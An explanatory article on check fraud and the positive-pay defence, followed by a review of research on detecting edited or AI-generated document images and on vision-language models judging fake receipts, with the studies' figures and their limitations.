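For most of the twentieth century, a paid check travelled back to the paying bank and often on to the customer, who could see if someone had changed the payee. The Boston Fed's *While More People Are Paying Electronically* explains that even when banks began sending check data electronically, the paper usually followed, because consumers and their banks wanted the originals back. Banks had been developing imaging systems since the late 1980s, but no bank had to accept an image in place of the paper.

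Then the attacks of September 11, 2001 disrupted the transport of checks. In 2003, Congress passed the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, known as Check 21. It gave a printout of a check's image, called a substitute check, the same legal standing as the original. A bank could therefore keep the paper, send the image, and print a substitute only if another bank insisted on one. According to Federal Reserve History, the Federal Reserve was receiving 98.4% of its checks electronically by 2010.

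The paying bank, which had been expected since *Price v. Neal* to recognise a forged signature, now usually receives only an image of the check. Banks commonly exchange these images in black and white at about 200 dots per inch, which is too coarse to show microprinting. A watermark doesn't appear in an ordinary scan, and a faint chemical stain may disappear in the conversion to black and white. The depositary bank can still inspect the paper if a customer hands it to a teller, but many customers now deposit checks by photographing them with a phone, so nobody at either bank handles the original.

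Check thieves appear to choose deposit methods that avoid bank staff. FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud*, an analysis of bank reports from 2023, found that they preferred to deposit stolen checks at cash machines or by remote deposit. The reports also mentioned poor counterfeits on the wrong kind of paper, which a teller might notice by touch but which is hard to see in a phone photograph.

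Imaging also made it harder to decide which bank bears the loss. Suppose a paying bank has an image of a check with the wrong payee. If a thief washed the original, the check is altered and the loss normally goes back to the depositary bank. If the thief printed a new check with a copied signature, it is a forgery and the paying bank normally bears the loss. The two can look identical in the image, and the paper check may have been destroyed by the time the banks dispute the loss. Since 2019, a Federal Reserve rule has required courts to presume in such disputes that the check was altered unless the evidence shows otherwise, which settles many of them without establishing what the thief did.

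### How positive pay works

Banks developed a better defence, called positive pay, for business customers. It works because a company knows which checks it has written.

1. The company sends its bank a list of the checks it has issued, with each one's number, date and amount, and sometimes the payee.
2. When a check arrives for payment, the bank's software looks up its number on the list and compares the other details.
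3. If they match, the bank pays.
4. If they don't, the bank holds the check and asks the company, usually with an image attached, whether to pay it or send it back. The company has to answer by a deadline, often the same day.

Suppose a company issues check 4127 to Harbor Plumbing for $1,850. A thief steals it from the mail, washes off the ink, and makes it payable to D. Cole for $8,850. Cole deposits it by phone, and his bank sends the image to the company's bank. The software there finds 4127 on the list at $1,850 and holds the check. An employee at the company sees a name she doesn't recognise on the image and rejects the check. The company loses nothing, but Cole's bank may lose money if he has already withdrawn some of the deposit, which is possible because US banks must generally make check deposits available by the second business day.

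The bank would have held the check even if the thief had matched the ink and handwriting perfectly, because the $8,850 on the check didn't match the $1,850 on the company's list. False alarms are also easy to resolve. If the company forgot to list a genuine check, the bank asks about it and the company approves it.

#### Frauds it doesn't catch

Positive pay protects only the details that the bank compares. The table shows what would probably happen to check 4127 in other circumstances.

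| What happens to the check | Number and amount compared | Payee compared too |
|---|---|---|
| Thief changes the amount | Held | Held |
| Thief changes only the payee | Paid | Held, if the software reads the name correctly |
| Thief leaves the front alone and forges Harbor Plumbing's endorsement | Paid | Paid |
| Thief prints a new check with a number that isn't on the list | Held | Held |
| Thief prints an exact copy and deposits it before the original arrives | Paid | Paid |
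| Company never enrolled the account | Paid | Paid |

The second of these frauds happened to a check for $382,210.15 that the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson wrote to Outdoor Life Network in October 2001. Someone changed the payee to "Diversified Business Enterpises, Inc" [sic] and deposited the check at a small New Jersey bank. The agency subscribed to Bank of America's positive pay service, but the service then compared only check numbers, dates and amounts. All three matched, so Bank of America paid the check.

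There had already been ten other frauds or attempted frauds on the agency's account. In at least one, the forger changed only the payee, and Bank of America refunded the agency for that check. In another, the forger changed both the payee and the amount, and positive pay stopped it. These are only a handful of checks, but they show that positive pay could miss a forgery that left the amount unchanged, even on an account where it caught a changed amount.

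The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld judgments for the agency against Bank of America, and for Bank of America against the New Jersey bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which had both handled the check. The outcome followed from the rule that the bank where a thief deposits an altered check is best placed to detect the alteration. That reasoning was weak in this case, because a teller in New Jersey might have wondered about the spelling but had no way to know that the agency had meant to pay Outdoor Life Network. The agency knew the intended payee, and comparing payee names would probably have stopped the payment.

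Many banks now offer payee matching. The software reads the payee's name from the check image and compares it with the list. This is harder than comparing numbers because names are often handwritten or abbreviated. A strict comparison holds many genuine checks, while a loose one misses small changes to the name.

Payee matching can't detect a forged endorsement, because the front of the check is unchanged. The Code's official comment describes an insurer that owes money to a Sarah Smith in Alabama but mails the check by mistake to a policyholder of the same name in Illinois, who endorses and cashes it. Legally her endorsement is a forgery, even though she signed her own name. The check would match the insurer's list in every detail. FinCEN also found cases in which thieves opened an account in the payee's name or a nearly identical one, often online and with false or stolen identity details.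 The paying bank can't detect this from its list, so the defence depends on how well the depositary bank checked its new customer's identity documents.

The list can also be wrong. An employee who can add entries to it can write a fraudulent check and list it, so the bank finds a match. Positive pay is mainly a service for businesses, so banks have no list to compare most personal checks against. The Code lets banks and customers change some of its rules by agreement, so a bank can also try to shift more of the risk to a business that declines the service.

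### How much check fraud remains

Americans write far fewer checks than they used to. Checks made up 57.8% of noncash payments in 2000 and 13.4% in 2015, according to the Atlanta Fed (2018). By 2022 they were about 5% of retail payments by number, but still 21% by value, according to Federal Reserve History.

Reports of fraud nevertheless rose. US financial institutions filed more than 350,000 reports of possible check fraud in 2021, which FinCEN says was 23% more than in 2020, and more than 680,000 in 2022. Much of the concern was about mail theft. Between late February and the end of August 2023, FinCEN received 15,417 reports of check fraud that began with stolen mail, covering more than $688 million. That total includes failed attempts and some double counting, so it isn't a measure of losses. The median report involved $14,215.

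Criminals had altered the stolen check in about 44% of cases, used it as a template for counterfeits in 26%, and fraudulently signed it in 20%. They changed the payee most often, ahead of the amount, and the simplest form of positive pay misses changes to the payee. Thieves may have learned to leave the amount alone, but another explanation is that they usually have to change the name on a stolen check to cash it, whatever security the bank uses.

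In January 2026, the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) surveyed 465 people who manage companies' cash and payments. Of these, 58% said their organisations had faced attempted or actual check fraud in 2025 (AFP, 2026), down from 63% in 2024 (AFP, 2025). Checks were still the most common target, well ahead of direct debits at 30% and wire transfers at 25%. AFP attributes the recent decline to companies writing fewer checks. These percentages count organisations that faced at least one attempt, so they don't show how often the attempts succeeded or how much positive pay helped.

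In the same survey, 87% of organisations used checks and 72% planned to continue for the foreseeable future. Some 68% said they paid vendors by check because the vendors required it.

The US government has gone further. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to stop issuing paper checks by the end of that September, with exceptions for people without bank accounts and some other cases. According to the order, Treasury checks were 16 times as likely as electronic payments to be reported lost, stolen, altered or returned as undeliverable, though that figure mixes fraud with ordinary postal problems. The government decided to replace most of its paper checks even though the Treasury already ran an online service, which most issuers lack, where banks can compare a Treasury check with the government's record of issuing it.

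### How far the comparison with other documents goes

Positive pay works because of features of checks that have little to do with forgery. The account holder already records every check it writes as part of its own bookkeeping. Each check has a number and must reach one particular bank before money leaves the account. That bank already has a secure connection to the account holder. Both can lose money to fraud, so they have reason to pay for the service and answer each other's questions promptly.

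A restaurant receipt has few of these features. The restaurant probably has a till record of a $48 lunch, but an employer would have to check with that restaurant and hundreds of others its employees visit. The restaurants have little reason to help, because they lose nothing if the employer pays a false claim. A payslip is somewhat more promising because the employer named on it has a payroll record, though a small employer may be a friend of the loan applicant. A bank has the full record behind a bank statement, but normally needs its customer's permission to show it to a lender. Obtaining such confirmation is a separate problem from detecting forgeries.

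A matching record also can't show that a payment is deserved. If a company writes a check to pay a shell company's invoice, that check is on the list like any other.

Some verifiers of other documents have their own records to check against but may not be using them. An employer that issues company cards can compare a receipt's merchant, date and total with the card record before anyone examines the image. This would catch an invented card purchase even if the receipt looked real. It would not catch a personal lunch charged to the card, and it could not check purchases made in cash.

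## How do specialised detectors find tampering in an image?

Most verifiers have nothing like a bank's list of issued checks, so they have to look for evidence of forgery in the image itself. A specialised detector is a model trained only to find such evidence. It measures whether some pixels differ statistically from those around them, or whether the image contains patterns typical of image generators. Many of these traces are too faint for a person to see. The detector doesn't judge whether the document's contents are plausible, such as whether lunch would cost $98.

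### Traces of editing

Suppose an employee photographs a $48 restaurant receipt and changes the 4 to a 9 before uploading the image. The camera has already left traces across the whole photograph. Its sensor has small imperfections, and most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, so the camera's software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves regular patterns. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) explains that such patterns are very weak but that software can bring them out by filtering away the visible content. If the employee drew the 9 on a computer or copied it from another picture, the pattern will probably break off around it.

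JPEG compression leaves a second kind of trace. A JPEG encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to describe each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from flat to finely striped. To save space, it then rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size, which it records in a quantisation table in the file. The rounding leaves a faint grid along the edges of the blocks. Text pasted at an arbitrary position keeps its old grid, which has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the one around it.

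Saving a JPEG twice also leaves a detectable pattern. If the first save rounds an amount to a multiple of 5, the result is 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on. If the second save rounds these to multiples of 3, they become 0, 6, 9, 15 and 21, so 3, 12 and 18 hardly ever occur. A digit drawn between the two saves has gone through only the second rounding, so its blocks can contain the missing values.

*Towards Robust Tampered Text Detection in Document Image* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides text tampering into copy-move (moving part of an image elsewhere in the same image), splicing (pasting in part of another image) and generation (replacing an area with new, plausible content). If the employee copied a 9 from the receipt's phone number, the copy would have the right font, paper and camera noise. But it would match the original 9 almost pixel for pixel, which two printed digits in a photograph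 never do. This clue doesn't help with a payslip exported directly from payroll software, because every 9 may already be identical.

In ordinary photographs, detectors can also use visible faults at the edge of a pasted object, such as a change in texture or lighting. Documents offer much less of this evidence because the background is usually one colour and neighbouring text has the same font and size. *Visual Text Processing*, a 2025 review, gives the same reason why altered text is harder to detect in documents than on signs and shopfronts.

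Image generators also leave traces. Many compose a picture in a small, compressed form and then enlarge it with a neural network, which can leave repeating patterns. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, also mention unusual frequencies and inconsistencies between neighbouring patches. Some detectors pass an image through a generator and measure how much it changes, because generated images tend to change less than real ones. Fu and colleagues add that AI editing can smooth away the sharp boundaries that older tampering detectors relied on.

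Messaging apps and upload forms often shrink and recompress pictures, which can erase all these traces. Qu and colleagues note that an earlier method based on double compression works poorly if someone compresses the document more than once after altering it. Honest people also alter parts of images, for example by blacking out an account number on a bank statement, and a detector can't infer the reason from the pixels.

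### TruFor

TruFor is a general detector for photographs that combines the colour image with a "noise fingerprint", a map of the traces left by the camera and later processing. Guillaro and colleagues trained it in three stages.

The network first learned to extract the fingerprint, using 24,757 unedited photographs from 1,475 camera models. Its training data were squares of 64 by 64 pixels, cut from these photographs and altered with 512 combinations of resizing, compression and lighting changes. It learned to produce the same output for two squares if they shared a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and different outputs otherwise. This training required no examples of forgery. A genuine photograph gives a fairly regular fingerprint, and a pasted area tends to interrupt it.

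They then trained a second network on genuine and manipulated images, with labels showing which pixels had changed. This network takes both the colour image and the fingerprint, and gives each pixel an anomaly score. Some areas of genuine photographs are also statistically unusual, so in the third stage the researchers trained TruFor to produce a confidence map, which estimates where the anomaly scores are likely to be right. TruFor gives doubtful areas less weight when it combines the scores into one integrity score for the whole image. For the altered receipt, a verifier would get that score and a heat map that ideally highlights the 9.

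Across seven sets of photographs, TruFor had an average balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 64.9% for the next best detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of forgeries flagged and the share of genuine images accepted, so guessing gives 50%. On the researchers' own set of 1,000 manipulated images, TruFor's accuracy was about 90% both before and after resizing, but 67.5% when the images were also recompressed.

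#### How F1 works

Most of the results in this field concern how well a detector finds the altered pixels, and researchers usually report them as F1. This combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that someone really altered, with recall, which here means the share of altered pixels that the detector flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A detector that flags every altered pixel and an equal number of unaltered ones has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

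On one set of photographs, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.465 after the images had passed through WhatsApp. On another set, it fell only from 0.737 to 0.713. A company therefore can't assume that compression lowers F1 by a fixed amount, and would have to test images that had gone through its own upload form.

TruFor can't detect wholly generated images, as Guillaro and colleagues acknowledge. It finds areas that don't match the rest of an image, and a receipt made entirely by one generator may be consistent throughout.

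### The DocTamper detector

Qu and colleagues designed the Document Tampering Detector (DTD) specifically for documents. It is also known as DocTamper, the name of their dataset. The dataset has 170,000 altered images in English and Chinese, made automatically from about 50,000 contracts, invoices, receipts and other documents. Their software copied text between places where the size and colours matched, or erased words and drew new ones in a similar style. In this dataset, "generation" means ordinary text drawing, not generative AI.

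One part of the detector's network processes the picture, and the other processes the DCT values for the picture's brightness together with the quantisation table from the file. The second part produces one set of features for each 8 by 8 block, so that a break in the JPEG grid lines up with the corresponding place in the picture. The network then merges the outputs of both parts, compares them at several scales, and marks the pixels it classifies as altered.

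The model learned poorly when it was trained on heavily compressed images from the start. Qu and colleagues therefore began with lightly compressed images, where the traces of tampering were clear, and gradually increased the compression.

The detector's F1 was 0.792 on test images from the same sources as its training images, and 0.816 and 0.754 on two test sets from other sources. Without the JPEG information, the scores fell to 0.666, 0.617 and 0.639. Later document detectors use the same kind of information, including the one in *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (2026).

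These tests were easier than a real fraud case in an important respect, because the same software had made the alterations in all three sets, even though the documents in the last two were unfamiliar. Qu and colleagues also compressed the test images to the same range of quality as the training images.

### What happens without retraining

A company that downloads a published detector seldom has thousands of labelled forgeries of its own documents to train it on. Zhao, Xia and colleagues tested this situation in *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (March 2026) by running 14 published detectors exactly as released, which is called a zero-shot test. Seven detectors were made for photographs in general and seven for documents. The eight datasets included receipts, identity cards and street signs. The researchers left out vision-language models trained for forensics because those usually answer in words or rough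 boxes instead of marking pixels.

Three of the ten authors, including the corresponding author, work at Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection. People at Scam.ai also wrote several other key studies. The company benefits if free detectors look unreliable, though Zhao and colleagues released their code so others can repeat the tests.

The table gives results for the two detectors described above. Pixel AUC measures how well a detector ranks altered pixels above unaltered ones in the same image. To label pixels as altered or unaltered, a detector also needs a cut-off, and the standard one is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the F1 each detector would have achieved with the best cut-off for each image, which nobody could choose without already knowing which pixels were altered.

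| Detector | Images | Pixel AUC | F1 at 0.5 | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocTamper detector | DocTamper test images | 0.988 | 0.682 | 0.786 |
| DocTamper detector | T-SROIE (360 altered receipts) | 0.872 | 0.021 | 0.106 |
| DocTamper detector | Receipt Forgery (35 altered receipts) | 0.813 | 0.003 | 0.046 |
| TruFor | DocTamper test images | 0.762 | 0.154 | 0.232 |
| TruFor | T-SROIE (360 altered receipts) | 0.978 | 0.664 | 0.697 |
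| TruFor | Receipt Forgery (35 altered receipts) | 0.743 | 0.203 | 0.263 |

Zhao and colleagues found that detectors can have a high pixel AUC but an F1 near zero. On the T-SROIE receipts, the DocTamper detector has an AUC of 0.87, meaning it ranks a random altered pixel above an unaltered one 87% of the time, but its F1 is 0.021. The paper's summary gives a pixel AUC of at least 0.76, which is somewhat overstated because many of its results are lower, including TruFor's on two datasets.

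On six of the eight datasets, no detector reached an F1 of 0.3. TruFor and a document detector called CAFTB-Net tied for the highest average, 0.34, so training on documents gave no overall advantage. Zhao and colleagues think document detectors had learned the marks of the particular software used to alter their training images. Qu and colleagues had reported an F1 of 0.993 for their detector on T-SROIE, but they presumably trained it on other receipts from that set, and they scored it differently. Even so, the drop to 0.021 suggests that a detector's published result may be a very poor predictor of how it will perform on another company's receipts.

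#### Why small alterations are hard to find

Researchers usually test detectors on photographs in which the altered area covers 10 to 30% of the image. In the document datasets for which Zhao and colleagues give figures, the typical share ranges from 0.27% (the median for Receipt Forgery) to 4.17%.

If someone alters 0.27% of a page of one million pixels, 2,700 pixels change. A detector that finds all of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest also flags 9,973 unaltered pixels, so it is right about 21% of the pixels it flags. Its F1 is 0.35, although its pixel AUC is at least 0.99. If someone had altered 20% of the page, a detector with the same error rates would be right about 96% of the pixels it flagged, and its F1 would be 0.98.

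This is the same base-rate problem that arises with documents, but at the level of pixels. Pixel AUC can still look good because it doesn't depend on the proportion of altered pixels.

#### How much a better cut-off helps

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main fault is the cut-off of 0.5, which companies could correct without retraining. However, their explanation is inconsistent. They say that detectors such as TruFor flag about 15 to 25% of the pixels in a document. But only about 1% of a typical T-SROIE receipt is altered, so a detector that flagged even 15% of it could have an F1 of at most about 0.12, and TruFor averaged 0.664. The new cut-offs that helped were between 0.02 and 0.15, which means those detectors had been flagging too few pixels at 0.5, rather than too many.

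According to the paper's abstract, setting a cut-off on ten sample images closes 39 to 55% of the gap between the actual and best possible F1, but the detailed results link the 55% to 200 images. In that case, the F1 of a detector called PSCC-Net rose from 0.104 to 0.255 with ten images and to 0.319 with 200. But the paper's main table gives its starting F1 as 0.316, and if that is right, ten images made it worse. The starting F1 is consistent for another detector, FFDN, whose score on the T-SROIE receipts more than doubled from 0.043 to 0.102 but was still very low.

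The researchers adjusted the cut-off for only 8 of 112 combinations of detector and dataset. They mostly chose ones that seemed likely to improve, but some got worse. Adjusting the cut-off is easy enough for a company to try, provided it checks the result on other documents, but it won't make these detectors good at finding altered receipts. On the Receipt Forgery images, the highest F1 of any detector was 0.32 even with the best cut-off for each image, so the detectors' scores are often wrong.

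The Receipt Forgery results are best treated as approximate because they come from only 35 altered receipts. The labels are rectangles, so a detector that traced a changed digit perfectly would score lower for leaving out the paper around it. The images appear to come from a dataset that Martínez Tornés (2023), in *ICDAR 2023 Find it again*, describes as scans that people altered by copying, imitating or deleting text, but Zhao and colleagues call them smartphone photographs, which would contain different traces.

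A lender or employer usually needs to know whether to accept a document, not which pixels changed. Zhao and colleagues measured only how well detectors located alterations in forged images and left classifying whole documents for later work, so their benchmark gives no recall or false positive rate for documents. A detector that locates alterations poorly could still help flag forgeries if it marked even fewer pixels as suspicious in genuine receipts, but these results don't show whether that happens.

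### Documents made or edited by AI

The DOCFORGE-BENCH images contain little generative editing. One set of invented identity cards includes AI face swaps and replaced text, but none of the images come from recent general-purpose models. Two newer datasets cover such models much better.

#### AIGDoc

Fu and colleagues first tested whether synthetic documents are harder to detect than other synthetic images. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects, and used the same generators to make a synthetic version of each. They then set each of six detectors to a false positive rate of 5%. The strongest detector, DDA, caught 72.7% of the synthetic images of other subjects but only 59.4% of the synthetic documents. These figures measure recall for whole images rather than pixel maps, so they are closer to what a verifier needs.

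Detection is difficult partly because much of a page is blank. Many detectors examine only a square at the centre of an image, and on a document that square may contain very little evidence. The detector DDA caught 44.6% of the synthetic documents when Fu and colleagues gave it areas with no text, and 63.1% when they gave it areas with dense text. Dense text also lowered most detectors' scores for both genuine and synthetic documents, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 could hide the improvement.

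AIGDoc contains about 27,000 synthetic documents in 17 groups. Some are wholly generated. In others, an AI model has edited a field, such as an amount or date, in either a photograph or a document that began as a computer file. Half the images in each test are genuine, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2%. Fu and colleagues also trained their own detector, which reached 69.5% when they used ordinary photographs for training and a central square of each image. Using the area with the most text instead raised this to 79.1%, and training on 46,000 document images raised it to 85.3%. To make the synthetic half of each training pair, they passed a genuine document through the part of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator, that compresses and rebuilds images. The two versions looked nearly the same, which encouraged the model to learn the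 generator's traces instead of the subject matter. None of the generators in the test had produced training images.

| Synthetic documents | PROBE | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs edited by Seedream 4.5 | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Photographs edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 81.8% | 97.3% |
| Wholly generated by GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Wholly generated by Nano-Banana-2 | 63.9% | 60.5% |
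| Photographs edited by Nano-Banana-2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Born-digital documents edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 65.6% |
| Born-digital documents edited by Nano-Banana-2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 17 groups | 70.2% | 85.3% |

Although the average was 85.3%, the trained detector was almost perfect on some generators and at or only slightly above chance on Google's Nano-Banana-2. Forgers can choose the generator that detectors handle worst, and anyone can use Nano-Banana-2.

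Some accuracies were below 50%, and on the born-digital documents edited by Nano-Banana-2, PROBE had an AUC of 0.0. This means it scored practically every genuine document as more suspicious than every edited one. A detector that found no traces of editing would have an AUC of about 0.5. The reversal suggests that PROBE's scores depended on some incidental difference between the two groups, such as image size or compression. Such differences could also have inflated some of the very high results.

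#### DanceText

The other dataset, DanceText, comes from a team that includes two of the researchers behind DocTamper. In *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image* (2026), Qu, Zhong and colleagues collected 144,657 genuine images containing text, from 108 categories, and made 793,731 counterfeits. They trained eight detectors on images from only five of their generators and kept the rest for testing. They also had people make 12,000 counterfeits by hand with four commercial editing apps, and processed these to mimic ordinary use, for instance by sending them through social media.

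Each detector had to label an image as genuine, wholly generated or partly edited, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. If it found edits, it also had to locate the altered text. F1 here counts pieces of text instead of pixels, so the scores aren't comparable with those from DOCFORGE-BENCH. The table shows the results for the best detector, the researchers' own DS-Net.

| Test images | Correct label | F1 for locating altered text |
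|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 93.2% | 0.836 |
| New types of image | 94.0% | 0.861 |
| New languages | 92.6% | 0.721 |
| New generators | 80.8% | 0.687 |
| New generators and new types of image | 67.9% | 0.453 |
| Made by hand with commercial apps | 61.7% | 0.123 |

With this much varied training data, new types of document caused no trouble when the generator was familiar, but new generators did. DS-Net has a component meant to reduce this dependence on familiar generators. During training, the researchers shuffled patches of other AI-made pictures to make the subject unrecognisable, which left mainly the generators' traces to learn from. This helped, since the other detectors scored only about 75 or 76% on new generators, but it recovered only part of the loss.

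The largest drop was on images from the commercial apps, where DS-Net barely beat the other detectors. Qu and colleagues think that the apps' private models make more realistic edits and that the apps' later processing hides some of the traces. A business can't know which tool made the next forgery it receives, so the last three rows are a better guide than the 93.2%. Even when DS-Net labels an image from one of these apps correctly, it usually can't show an employee or loan officer which text to question.

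## How does a vision-language model judge a document?

An employer can ask a vision-language model whether a receipt looks genuine and why. Unlike a specialised detector, the model can read the merchant's name, add up the items and compare the tax with the local rate. But it often works from a coarser version of the image, which may lack the faint pixel traces that specialised detectors look for.

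### How the model takes in an image

Developers use different methods and don't publish all the details, but most models follow roughly the same steps. Suppose an employee uploads a 3,024 by 4,032 pixel phone photo of a receipt.

1. If the image exceeds the service's size limit, the service shrinks it, say to 1,152 by 1,536 pixels. Each new pixel is then a blend of about seven old ones.
2. Software cuts the smaller image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, this image makes 72 columns and 96 rows, or 6,912 patches.
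3. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. It adjusts each list to take account of the other patches, so the numbers for half a digit also reflect the rest of the digit and its neighbours.
4. Many models merge neighbouring patches, often four into one, which here leaves 1,728 lists. The language model processes these as tokens, alongside the tokens of the written question, and produces its answer one token at a time.

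Shrinking the image can remove much of the evidence of editing. After this reduction, the 8-pixel blocks of a JPEG are only about 3 pixels wide, with blurred edges. The camera's colour pattern is even finer, so shrinking mostly averages it away. But a printed digit that was 40 pixels tall is still about 15 pixels tall and easy to read. The service also decodes the file into pixels, so the model doesn't receive the quantisation table that the DocTamper detector relies on.

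The encoder may discard more detail. Developers train encoders largely to match pictures with text, which rewards keeping the fact that a picture shows a restaurant receipt for $48 but does little to reward keeping faint noise. Models could still use pixel evidence in principle. A small screenshot may need no shrinking, and some models process large images in tiles at full resolution.

Ordinary compression can destroy the pixel patterns that some detectors rely on while leaving text legible. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested NPR, a specialised detector that looks for patterns between neighbouring pixels, on images made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. NPR caught 81.2% of them, but after moderate JPEG compression it caught almost none in any of six image categories.

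### What the contents can reveal

Suppose the $48 receipt lists three items at $19.50, $16.00 and $8.84. They add up to $44.34, tax at 8.25% is $3.66, and the total is $48.00. If an image generator prints the subtotal as $44.84, the receipt looks no different, but the sum is wrong. A model can look for several contradictions like this, but most of them can also occur on a genuine receipt.

| Check | Possible sign of forgery | Innocent explanation |
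|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The items don't add up to the subtotal | A discount, or a line hidden by a crease |
| Tax | The tax doesn't match the local rate | Some items are exempt |
| Address | The town is "Anytown, USA", or the phone code belongs elsewhere | The owner kept an old number after moving |
| Date and time | The till printed a lunch receipt at 3 a.m. | The till's clock is wrong |
| Plausibility | A pharmacy sold car tyres | It is an unusual shop |
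| Agreement between fields | The receipt lists four items but counts three | The till counts a meal deal as one item |

The model also has to read the receipt correctly. If it mistakes an 8 for a 3 on crumpled paper, it may report that a genuine receipt doesn't add up. A company can do the arithmetic more reliably by extracting the text and running a few lines of code. A vision-language model is more useful for working out which lines belong in the subtotal, or for noticing that a shop is unlikely to sell what the receipt lists.

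A forger who gets the figures and the address right will pass all these checks.

### GPT4o-Receipt

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), another study from Scam.ai, tested how well models could use such evidence. The researchers made 935 fake receipts for 159 kinds of merchant. First, GPT-4o wrote the text of each receipt, with 8 to 10 items, 8.25% tax and a total. Then GPT-Image-1 turned that text into a realistic photograph, with creases and a background. They added 300 photographs of real receipts from two public collections.

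In February 2026, five models assessed all 1,235 images without any training on the task. For each receipt, a model had to rate the visual realism from 1 to 5, check the sum, tax, rounding, address, items and date, and then decide whether AI had generated the image. The last column of the table shows how often each model reported a wrong sum on a fake receipt.

| Verifier | Recall | False positive rate | Fakes reported to have a wrong sum |
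|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 97.2% | 7.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| 30 human annotators | 77.0% | 12.0% | Not asked |

Claude Sonnet missed 26 of the 935 fakes and wrongly flagged 21 of the 300 genuine receipts. Grok 4 missed only one fake, but it called nearly everything fake, including about 271 of the genuine receipts. LLaMA 4 Scout accepted nearly every receipt as genuine. An employer choosing between these models would learn little from recall alone, or from a general claim that AI can detect fake receipts.

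#### The role of wrong sums

Zhang, Ren and colleagues conclude that arithmetic was the main evidence. Image generators draw numbers as shapes without calculating them, so a generated subtotal may look plausible but be wrong. The errors could also have come from the first stage, where GPT-4o wrote the text and may not have calculated the totals.

The percentages support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because they count only the errors that the models reported. The researchers write in one place that they confirmed the errors were real, and in another that they had no independently verified arithmetic labels. They also report these rates only for fake receipts. Grok 4 called 90.3% of genuine receipts fake, and it may have reported wrong sums on many of those too. A model that has already classified a receipt as fake may be more likely to report errors in it.

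A forger could calculate the totals correctly before generating the image. To estimate how this would affect detection, Zhang, Ren and colleagues rescored their results. They counted a verdict of "fake" only if the model had also rated the receipt's realism at 2 or lower, or had found a factual problem such as an implausible address. Claude Sonnet's F1 for whole receipts fell from 0.975 to 0.918, and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. GPT-5 Nano's fell more, from 0.685 to 0.518.

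Claude Sonnet's F1 of 0.918 implies a recall of about 85 to 87%, so it would miss four or five times as many fakes as before, though the researchers describe the best models as "surprisingly resilient".

The recount also used no new images. The models had rated realism and checked facts in the same answers as their arithmetic, so a wrong sum may have lowered the realism rating too. A convincing test would need generated receipts with correct sums and real addresses. Some of these fakes had placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA", which are as easy to correct as the sums.

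#### The comparison with people

The 30 annotators rated only how the receipts looked, typically spending 14 seconds on each. Zhang, Ren and colleagues didn't ask them to check the sums or decide whether a receipt was fake. Instead, the researchers later counted an average rating of 3 or lower as a verdict of "fake". A cutoff of 4 would have raised recall from 77.0% to 93.1% and the false positive rate from 12.0% to 30.7%. The study therefore doesn't show that Claude Sonnet is better than an expense auditor, who can decide directly whether a receipt is fake and check its sums with a calculator.

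The researchers also argue that human annotators were better than the models at seeing visual faults, because the annotators' average ratings of real and fake receipts differed by 1.87 points, compared with 1.38 for Claude Sonnet. But Claude Sonnet rated 97.2% of the fakes 3 or lower, while the annotators rated only 77.0% that low. We would also need to know how many genuine receipts Claude Sonnet rated 3 or lower to decide who judged appearance better.

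Each receipt also received few ratings. The researchers say they assigned each annotator about 100 receipts, but the rating counts they report average only about 46 per person. When two or more people rated the same receipt, their ratings fell on the same side of the cut-off 77.4% of the time.

#### How the images were chosen

About 76% of the receipts were fake, far more than an employer would expect. This raises accuracy and F1 for any model inclined to answer "fake". A verifier that called every receipt fake would have an F1 of 0.862, slightly above the annotators' 0.852. The share of fakes doesn't affect recall or the false positive rate.

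All the fakes were PNG files and all the genuine receipts were JPEGs. A vision-language model normally receives the pixels and not the file extension, but JPEG compression leaves marks in the pixels. The fakes also mostly imitated North American shops, while the real receipts came from a wider range of countries. A model could therefore have separated the two groups partly by cues unrelated to forgery.

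Specialised detectors can depend heavily on cues such as file format. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) separated format from authenticity by testing detectors on 16 pairings of formats. The detector NPR had an average AUC of only 0.486, slightly worse than guessing, and an AUC of 0.132 in the worst pairing. Another detector, B-Free, averaged 0.804. It is unknown whether vision-language models also rely on file format, but Zhang, Ren and colleagues could have ruled this out by saving every receipt in the same format.

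### Do the signs survive a better generator?

GPT-Image-1 made every fake image in that study, and OpenAI has since released better models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-Image-2 to make 6,109 text-heavy images and combined them with 5,986 real ones. The images fell into six categories, including receipts, tables and screenshots. They tested one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, by asking it whether each image was real or generated.

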